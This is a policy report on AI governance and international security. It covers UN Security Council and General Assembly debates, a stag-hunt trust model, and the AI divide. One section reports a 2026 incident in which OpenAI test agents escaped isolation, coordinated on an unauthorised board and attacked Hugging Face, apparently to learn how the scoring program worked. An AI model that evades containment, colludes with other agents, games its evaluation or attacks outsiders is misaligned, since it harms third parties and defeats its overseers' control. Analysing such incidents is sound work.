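# AI governance and international peace: can states agree on norms and trust each other to keep them?

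## What norms, consensus and trust mean between states

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computing techniques that let machines recognise images, work with language or carry out multi-step tasks. Armed forces use it to sift intelligence, run supply lines and help choose targets. Companies build it mostly for ordinary commerce, but people can use some of the same products for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. For more than ten years, diplomats have discussed weapons that find and attack targets without further human action. Since 2023 they have also discussed many other AI issues, inside and outside the United Nations, and tried to agree on how states should behave.

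No authority above states can make them keep a promise about AI. The value of such a promise depends partly on its form, how states adopted it, and how far each government trusts the others.

### Forms of agreement

A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not it is law. One example is the non-use of nuclear weapons. No state has exploded one in war since 1945, and most governments would treat a first use as an outrage, although the nuclear powers have never signed a treaty that forbids it.

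Governments can put a norm in writing through a legally binding instrument or a political declaration. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that international law obliges its parties to keep. For instance, parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Convention of 1997 may not use, make or stockpile landmines. A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal duty. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments from both sides of the Cold War promised to respect one another's frontiers, but they deliberately did not make the text a treaty. A treaty is less useful than its legal force suggests if the most important states do not join. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine convention, so it does not bind them.

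Decision rules matter as much as form. Under consensus, a text passes only if no participating state formally objects, while a majority vote can adopt a text over objections but can't make the objectors comply. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India still has not signed, and the treaty has never entered into force because India and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

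States can also reduce suspicion through confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications, hotlines and visits that lower the risk of misreading another state without limiting its weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without giving up any missiles. Verification is how states check whether others are keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases to confirm that the missiles were gone.

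### Where states talk about AI

Talks on AI take place in many forums, most with their own subject and way of making decisions. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Another is REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

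| Forum | Subject | Decision rule | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Threats to peace, AI among them | Nine of 15 votes and no veto by a permanent member | 15 members; other states may speak in open debates |
| UN General Assembly | Military AI and civilian AI, in separate resolutions | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions; often consensus | All 193 UN members |
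| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Civilian AI only | Reports and discussion, no binding decisions | 40 experts on the Panel; states, companies and civil society in the Dialogue |
| CCW expert group | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | The treaty's 128 parties, with observers |
| REAIM summits | Military AI | Each state chooses whether to endorse the text | Governments, with companies and researchers |
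| AI summits since Bletchley Park (2023) | Mainly civilian AI | Each state chooses whether to sign | Invited governments, companies and researchers |
| United States–China talks | AI risks that concern both | Both must agree | The two governments |

Whether a text is adopted can depend on the forum. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so either country's objection would have been enough to block the resolution there.

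Consensus can look like more agreement than it is, because adopting a resolution without a vote shows only that no state chose to force one. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the official record lists as adopted without a vote. Spain had led the negotiations with Costa Rica, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), called this adoption by consensus and took it as a sign of broad support. Four weeks later, the United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council, and the next day it stayed away from the launch.

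### The line between military and civilian AI

Bruun and colleagues describe the governance of military AI and that of civilian AI as clearly separate within the UN. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, adding that the text "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". In its August 2025 resolution, it limited the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain.

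Negotiators tightened that limit as they went along. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation from which both bodies come. The 24 June draft added a clause that excluded the military development and use of AI from the scope of the resolution. By 17 July the draft extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and that wording survived. The change probably matters in practice, because under the June wording a Panel report might still have covered military uses, on the argument that the restriction applied to the resolution and not to the experts.

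The split lets a government that will not discuss its armed forces in front of the whole UN still join talks on technical standards or training, and it leaves arms-control diplomats with a subject they know. But it also leaves a gap, because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same product can serve peaceful and harmful ends. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, show that diplomats largely left the weaponisation of civilian AI out of the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, because military use was beyond the talks' scope. In the CCW and at the REAIM summits, they kept to AI developed in the military domain. As a result, none of these talks clearly covered a commercial model used to prepare a cyberattack on another country.

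AI also moves from commercial to military use. In a submission to the UN, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that grew out of the 2023 REAIM summit, warned that soldiers may repurpose commercial AI and that violent non-state groups may gain military capabilities from it.

Governments also disagree about where the military domain ends. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that some armed forces police borders, fight organised crime or bring relief after disasters, while others confine themselves to the battlefield. The same surveillance software could be military in one country and civilian in its neighbour. The paper presents such differences as useful context for negotiators rather than a barrier, which may be optimistic once an agreement imposes duties on only military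 or only civilian uses. The European Union has already begun to blur the distinction. In October 2025 the European Commission made defence one of the 11 flagship sectors of its strategy for spreading AI through the economy, which Bruun and colleagues call a departure from the EU's habit of keeping military and civilian AI apart.

### The security dilemma

Two governments that both want calm may still arm against each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of why. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw a weapon against themselves. Jervis thinks they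 were partly right, but that they often overlooked how Germany's colonies and trade were already at the mercy of the British fleet, whether or not anyone in London intended this.

Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts until they trap the stag. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit, and knowing this gives the others a reason to doubt him. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, the other standard game. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, at least if they play only once, so reassurance gives neither a reason to cooperate.

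### How much trust restraint requires

Trust between states is one state's estimate of how likely another is to keep a commitment it would gain by breaking. An example shows how much trust restraint can require. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build some military application of AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one builds while the other holds back, the builder gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. The numbers are illustrative.

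A does not know what B would gain by cheating, so it has to estimate the probability *p* that B will show restraint. On average, A can expect 4*p* if it shows restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it builds. Restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* is larger than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to show restraint will therefore build, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

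If A has early warning, it finds out that B is cheating soon enough to start a programme of its own, and its payoff from being betrayed rises from 0 to 1. Restraint is now worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The government with 60 per cent trust switches to restraint, even though its opinion of B has not changed.

Suppose instead that the warning is gone and the payoff from building alone is 5, not 3, perhaps because the state that gets there first expects a lasting lead. Building is then worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint 4*p*, so restraint would be better only if the probability *p* were above 2, which is impossible. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint does better by building, which yields 5 rather than 4. Restoring the warning doesn't change this, because restraint is then worth 1 + 3*p*, still one point less than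 building.

Fear and temptation therefore need different remedies. A state fears what it would lose by holding back while others build. Anything that limits the harm from a betrayal reduces this fear, such as earlier warning or the ability to catch up. Temptation comes from what a state would gain by building while others hold back. Other states can reduce it by raising the penalties for cheating or making shared restraint more valuable. A hotline does not change the incentives of a government that would rather win than be safe. Threatening cheaters with sanctions does little to reassure a government that expects to be ruined before the sanctions take effect.

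*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the general model that these numbers fit, and two of its results are less encouraging than the example. First, each state must trust the other. If B trusts A completely but A doubts B, A builds, and B foresees this and builds too. Second, trust above the threshold on both sides makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual building remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects the other to build has no better response than to build as well.

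They also separate mistrust, which is doubt about the other side's aims or capabilities, from misperception, which is a faulty view of what it has done. The distinction matters once states can observe each other before acting. Jervis observed that a state that can survive being cheated need not strike first out of fear, since it can wait and see. In the version of the model where A moves first and B responds to what it sees, A's threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 with the original payoffs, because B will match A if it builds, so building brings A a certain 2. But if B mistakes A's restraint for building one time in four, the threshold rises back to 2/3, even though neither state has cheated or changed its aims. Confidence-building measures address this kind of error, while verification supports what Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, called the ability to distinguish cooperation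 from defection.

A state can also try to raise another state's estimate of its trustworthiness directly. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that costly signals can do this when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Assurances that carry little risk don't work, because a government that plans to cheat can give them too.

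*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of that problem. The criticism seems fair when the games are used for prediction. Real governments choose how much to build, over many years and against several rivals, and Jervis himself noted that leaders cannot bind their successors. The games can't be used to calculate how much trust Washington and Beijing need. They are more useful for showing why a remedy that suits one situation can be useless in another.

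These situations are hard to tell apart in practice. Bruun and colleagues quote the US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this describes a government for which leading alone is worth the 5. It could equally describe a government that wants the lead because it fears getting the 0 if China leads. Both governments would build, and a rival would see much the same behaviour from either.

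Every attempt at agreement on AI therefore raises three questions. The first is what the states agreed and in what form. The second is whether the decision rule, a dispute over substance, or a government's wish to remain unconstrained prevented them from agreeing on more. The third is how the result affected trust, either by changing one state's estimate of another or by making a wrong estimate less dangerous.

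## The UN Security Council's debates on AI and peace

States discuss AI in several forums, but only the Security Council can make decisions that legally bind every UN member. The Council has debated AI every year since 2023 but has not adopted a framework for it. Several speakers have argued that governing AI will become central to international security, and in 2025 the Greek prime minister compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons.

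### The meetings from 2023 to 2026

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired it and called for worldwide governance of AI "because AI knows no borders". According to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), China worried that AI would become a "runaway horse", while the United States worried about its use for censorship and repression. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed some governments' suggestion that the UN create a body to govern AI.

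The United States convened the next meeting, on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Blinken said his country had been working to set rules for AI and mobilise a collective response. He pointed to a new international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

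Nine months later, the American position had nearly reversed. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, presided over an open debate on 24 September 2025, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States. He said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, concentrates power and makes tyrannical uses of AI more likely. According to the UN's transcript, he also listed "so-called existential risk" among ideological fixations that hold back progress. Instead of common rules, he offered exports of American AI to allies and trading partners.

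A new president took office between the two speeches. Any government that came to view American intentions more favorably after Blinken's speech had to reconsider after Kratsios's. Jervis had this problem in mind when he noted that leaders cannot bind their successors.

France invited company heads to the meeting of 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to ban the use of AI for developing biological weapons, agree on common tests for AI models, and set up international reporting of serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted governments accountable to their people to shape the most important decisions, rather than leave them to laboratories in San Francisco alone. Kratsios, however, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according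 to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the most recent debate, on 24 November 2026. Its theme was conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change. Representatives of 85 UN member states took part, as did the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a Microsoft vice-president, according to *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Huế ngày nay.

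Guterres named three main risks there, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Armies and armed groups are using more AI to gather intelligence and select targets. AI makes disinformation easier to produce and faster to spread. Commercial interests and rivalry between states are driving an "uncontrolled race", which also creates tension over energy, water and minerals. He called for confidence-building measures, including direct channels between governments to prevent misunderstanding and escalation, and repeated his demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

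### How AI could endanger peace

Boulanin and colleagues sort the dangers of civilian AI by cause. Misuse is the deliberate use of a product for a harmful purpose its makers did not intend. In an accident, a product used as intended does unintended harm. Structural risks come from AI's wider effects on society, such as sharper military competition, and may involve no culprit or malfunction. The distinction matters in the Security Council because sanctions and arms embargoes work best against a culprit.

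The main worry about military AI is speed. If software cuts the time an army needs to find and strike a target from hours to minutes, its opponent has only minutes to decide whether an attack is under way, and little time to call anyone. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in 2025 that AI shortens the time for diplomacy and makes it easier to go to war. He cited that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against another, along with cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

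The conflict is thin evidence for Asif's lessons, though they may be right. He spoke for one side and did not show that AI had influenced either country's decision to fight. The fighting also stopped after four days, so there was still time for diplomacy.

Amodei and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both warned that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. The sharpest dissent had come in December 2024 from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who saw no evidence that AI posed any existential risk, or even much more of a threat than search engines and textbooks. But LeCun was talking about the models of 2024, which he said could not really reason or plan, and his remark does not show whether those of 2026 are dangerous. Few governments can test the most advanced models themselves, so most diplomats had to decide which expert to believe. Common tests of the kind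 Amodei requested would make them less dependent on experts' opinions.

Diplomats worry about cyberattacks because AI gives more people access to skills that were once rare. Guterres said in 2025 that an attack using AI could disable critical infrastructure in minutes. The victim might need much longer to find out who was responsible.

He has also warned that a fabricated voice or video could derail a peace process. A well-known case of such a forgery comes from Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Boulanin and colleagues recount that an AI-generated recording, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud, appeared just before the vote, when parties were meant to keep election matters out of the media. The candidate denied that it was real and lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Experts still disagree about whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly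 shown that Russia helped to make it. A forgery might do more damage to ceasefire talks, where a handful of people decide and already distrust one another, but mediators can ask the supposed speaker in private whether it is real, which voters cannot do.

Loss of control is the most disputed of these dangers. In 2025 Bengio told the Council that scientists do not know how to build AI that will always follow instructions. He said that if past trends continue, some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He thought governments should plan for AI permanently escaping human control, even if the probability of this is small. Kratsios made his complaint about existential risk later in the same meeting.

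An arms race would make all this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has less patience for testing. Bengio returned to the subject in September 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" but a product of the companies' choices. That is only partly true, because a company can choose to slow down, but its government may not want it to if a rival country's companies carry on. The day before Bengio spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and would stay there.

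These mechanisms support the claim that AI matters for security, which hardly any government denies. Kratsios himself said in 2025 that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. But this claim alone does not show that states need to govern AI together. A country can regulate its own army's use of AI without help. The case for common rules is strongest where a country cannot regulate the source of the harm, such as a foreign laboratory whose product attacks its hospitals.

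### The attack on Hugging Face

A case of roughly that kind occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

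METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

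The incident is good evidence for a limited form of the loss-of-control argument, because a leading company failed to contain its own agents and they attacked an organization that had no part in the test. It is much weaker evidence of danger between states, because no government ordered the attack and the target was a business.

The damage is less worrying than the fact that OpenAI did not identify its agents as the probable attackers until a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a foreign defence ministry, its officials might have spent that week wondering whether the US government was responsible. A hotline would have been of limited use, because the US government could have said only that it had not ordered an attack, which a guilty government would also say. To reassure anyone, it would have needed records from OpenAI showing what had happened and a way for the other side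 to check them.

Both sides of the governance debate can cite the case. No international agreement obliged OpenAI to warn other governments, and the reporting system Amodei proposed would fill that gap. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) also reports that a UN-backed scientific panel responded to the breach by calling for stronger protections. Kratsios could answer that an American company found the cause, contained the agents and published an account without a global regulator.

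Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council in September that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Delangue has an interest in making this point, since his business depends on openly available models. His example still makes it harder to divide AI into safe products from one's own side and dangerous ones from the other.

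### What AI has done for peacekeeping

Guterres has spoken of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In December 2024 he said AI was already identifying food shortages, predicting displacement and helping to find landmines, and that it might soon detect unrest before violence began. In November 2026 he added that AI could let mediators consult thousands of people instead of a small group. Denmark's representative described in 2025 how software could combine data from satellites, drones and sensors, and alert peacekeepers when troops or artillery move during a ceasefire. Guyana's foreign minister wanted the Council to use AI to catch states and companies that evade its sanctions.

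Most of these statements are about what AI could do rather than what it has done, and Guterres gave no figures when he claimed in 2024 that it was already having success. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that there was "a clear lack of empirical data" on how much AI is used in conflicts and with what effect, and he proposed a worldwide survey. One of the few finished products described to the Council is a Swiss tool that analysed the records of ten Council meetings.

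Showing that early warning works would require comparing the forecasts with what later happened and checking whether anyone acted on them. Getting people to act is often the harder part. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force in Rwanda reported that an informant had told him of plans to exterminate Tutsis. UN headquarters refused him permission to raid the arms caches. Better prediction would not have changed that decision. Guterres says that technology cannot replace trust between people in resolving a conflict.

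### Who should make the rules

Kratsios stated his alternative to global governance most clearly in September 2026, when he said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. The democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a national legislature but not an international agency. The arrangement is less satisfactory for people in other countries. In 2025 Kratsios promised that American AI for national security would meet the privacy and civil liberties standards in American law, but a foreigner who doubts this can't vote in American elections and may not have access to an American court.

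Other governments put more weight on existing international law. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said in November 2026 that the use of AI in conflict must comply with international law, and that autonomous weapons should be addressed under the CCW. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that he also objected to export controls that deny technology to poorer countries. Denmark, Pakistan and Vietnam, which agree on little else about weapons, have all told the Council that international law applies to AI.

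Existing law covers some dangers of AI better than others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, so a party that used AI to develop them would already be breaking it. The law offers much less for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and a government is generally not responsible for a private company's actions unless it directed or controlled them. Neither the convention nor humanitarian law requires companies to test their models or governments to warn others when the tests go wrong.

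Russia objects to the Security Council as a venue for discussing AI. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Russia opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Council and criticised what it saw as Western attempts to dominate AI governance. In 2025 its representative said he found it difficult to see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace, and that Western states had too many of the 15 seats. Yet in the same speech he said that the AI race could, like the arms race, threaten humanity's future, a danger that seems to fall well within that mandate. The complaint about seats would have more force coming from the 178 UN members without one, because Russia has a permanent seat and can veto any resolution the West might draft.

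China has taken nearly the opposite view of the Council. In 2025 its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance indispensable. He wanted rules based on broad consensus and an end to building "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on technology exports. In September 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony. RTTNews' *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026) took this as a reference to the United States.

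China risks little by making this proposal, even if Fu was sincere. Because rules would need consensus, China could block any it disliked, and while the United States refuses to negotiate, nobody will find out which rules China would accept. Kydd argued that assurances persuade only when an untrustworthy state would hesitate to give them, so a sceptical American official would have little reason to change his mind.

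The speeches also gave little indication of what the two rivals would discuss elsewhere. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that, before their presidents met that week, the United States and China had talked about notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

### What the Council can do

On paper, the Security Council has broad powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions, authorise force and oblige every member to change its laws. It used the last of these powers in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to stop such groups from using AI models to acquire these weapons, and it would probably be the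 easiest AI measure to justify under the Council's existing practice.

A Security Council resolution setting rules for AI would need nine votes and no veto. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, are both permanent members, so the Council cannot impose a rule on either against its will. Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes.

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, also blames the UN's slow pace and describes many of its procedures as products of the telegram era. Slowness can't be the main problem, though, because the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. On AI, the permanent members disagree about whether the Council should make rules at all.

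Even some governments that want the Security Council to discuss AI have limited aims. South Korea held its 2025 debate to foster "a shared understanding" of the opportunities and challenges, according to a programme published by the United Nations. Latvia put AI at the centre of its presidency in November 2026, but its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said the Council did not intend to set up a global regulatory framework, which she regarded as the General Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

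The Council can take smaller steps without a framework. It already writes the mandates of peacekeeping missions, so it could specify in them how a mission may use AI and who is responsible for mistakes, as Guyana proposed in 2025. Slovenia asked for regular briefings from the secretary-general on AI and security. Members can also hold meetings on AI outside the Council's official proceedings. Switzerland organised such a meeting in May 2024, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025.

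Latvia and Greece have created an Informal Expert Group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first session in November 2026. The Council's older informal expert groups, on the protection of civilians and on women in peace processes, bring diplomats and specialists together in private and take no decisions. If the new group works the same way, Russian, Chinese and American diplomats could hear a technical account of an incident like the one in July without first agreeing on who may regulate AI. Greece leaves the Council at the end of 2026, so Latvia will then have to run the group alone or find another partner.

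## AI governance for development at the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly has agreed on far more about AI than the Security Council has, which supports the Latvian ambassador's view that a global framework is the Assembly's job. No member has a veto there, and most members are developing countries, which treat civilian AI largely as a matter of development. In UN terms, development means progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims such as ending hunger and providing good schooling that all members adopted in 2015 and hope to meet by 2030. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI without a vote. The United States broke this pattern in February 2026 by asking for a vote on the membership of a panel of scientists.

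### Who has AI and who does not

The AI divide is the gap between countries that have the computing power, data and skills for AI and those that do not. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15 per cent, and all other countries held the remaining 10 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The exact shares of computing power are uncertain because researchers do not know about every cluster, but the ranking would change only if they had missed a very large amount of computing power.

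A country without its own computing clusters can still rent computing power abroad or use a foreign chatbot, so the Panel counts more than access as part of the divide. It also considers whether a country can train and keep specialists, and whether its officials understand AI well enough to regulate it. Language matters too, because developers build and test their models for a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a product that passes an English safety test may fail in Kinyarwanda.

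Few poor countries help to write such tests. The Panel cites a UN Trade and Development count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. That count predates the Geneva meeting of July 2026, to which 163 countries sent delegations. But attending a meeting is much easier than shaping a technical standard, which takes engineers who can run the tests themselves. Most rich governments are also short of such engineers.

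Dependence on foreign AI also gives the supplier's government some power over the user. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists. Participants said that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to advanced American models. The US government had recently delayed the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5. If America's partners worry about losing access, countries with less influence in Washington have more reason to worry.

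### How the divide could feed conflict

The Panel raises the concern that if AI moves income from workers to the owners of a few foreign companies, governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less. A poor state with shrinking revenue and many unemployed graduates would probably be easier to destabilise. This is a long chain of causes, however, and no well-documented conflict has arisen this way.

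Resentment between governments is a more direct route, and it has damaged cooperation on shared dangers before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. Governments did not agree on a system for sharing both viruses and vaccines until 2011. A government that felt shut out of AI could similarly refuse to report accidents or to enforce safety rules that it saw as protecting foreign companies.

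India's objection to export controls, which its ambassador repeated in the Security Council in November 2026, comes from its experience with them. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell the Indian Institute of Science a powerful Cray supercomputer, fearing that India would use it for weapons, and India started a programme to build its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips India and most other countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the main limits took effect.

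The United States argues for controls because a chip that can train a medical model can also train a military one, and the seller cannot supervise its use after delivery. This argument is serious, but it also explains why India feels aggrieved, since no promise of peaceful use could fully answer it. This is another example of the security dilemma, and hospitals and universities are among those harmed.

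### What AI has done for the development goals

The clearest gains come from products built for one task. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the United Nations report, the programme saved the sight of thousands, but only in combination with an existing care network that treated patients after the scan. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software could detect the disease, but patients would have nowhere nearby to get treatment.

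A trial in Türkiye shows how easily an education ministry could misjudge an AI product if it looked only at students' practice scores. Nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics, some without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with a tutoring program that gave hints. During practice, chatbot users did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and tutoring program users did 127 per cent better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, which suggests that they had used it in place of learning the material. The tutoring program reduced this harm.

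Evidence on hunger is encouraging, but the gains are harder to credit to AI. Deployments in 12 countries suggest that families eat better and skip fewer meals when a forecast of drought or crop failure triggers early help. AI can speed up the forecasts by automating monitoring, which can cut reporting times from weeks or months to hours. But the help itself, often cash, probably produced most of the benefit, and an older forecasting method might also have triggered it.

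Researchers know much less about AI's effect on economic growth. Forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a 5–7 per cent rise in output over the same period. Most studies come from the United States and Europe and cover large firms and formal jobs, so their results may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. The Panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Large gains from AI could likewise come later even if gains are weak now, but this is not certain.

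Some effects of AI work against the development goals. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. Data centres use growing amounts of energy and water, discarded hardware adds to electronic waste, and much of the harm falls on poorer countries. A quarter of the world's people are still offline and cannot use the AI products that might help them.

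Sustainable development therefore depends less on AI governance than diplomats often imply. Most of these products depend on clinics, teachers and a steady power supply, which a government can provide without an international agreement. The case for acting together is stronger for problems a country cannot solve alone, such as getting access to chips, testing foreign models, or supporting languages with too few speakers to interest a company.

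### How the Assembly reached agreement

The United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on civilian AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes both its statement that AI could speed progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals and its warning that improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges". He finds the same pairing of promise and danger in texts from many international bodies. The pairing helps negotiators because governments that mainly want growth and governments that mainly want safety can each find language to support.

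China sponsored the next resolution, in July 2024, with American support. It dealt with capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with infrastructure, training and institutions. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, mildly criticising American export controls without requiring anyone to lift them.

The Assembly moved from general aims to new institutions with the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. Members decided to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*. This slightly overstated the agreement among members, since Russia had tried at the last moment to amend the Pact to bar UN interference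 in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 after several months of negotiation on the details. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", but that this should not be taken as giving up its main demands, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Those demands included substantial help with capacity and a real part in decisions. The European Union had pressed for a scientifically independent panel and a dialogue open to companies and civil society. Both could support the resolution because it created the institutions the EU wanted, gave developing countries a place in them,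 and left the question of money for later.

### The design of the Panel and the Dialogue

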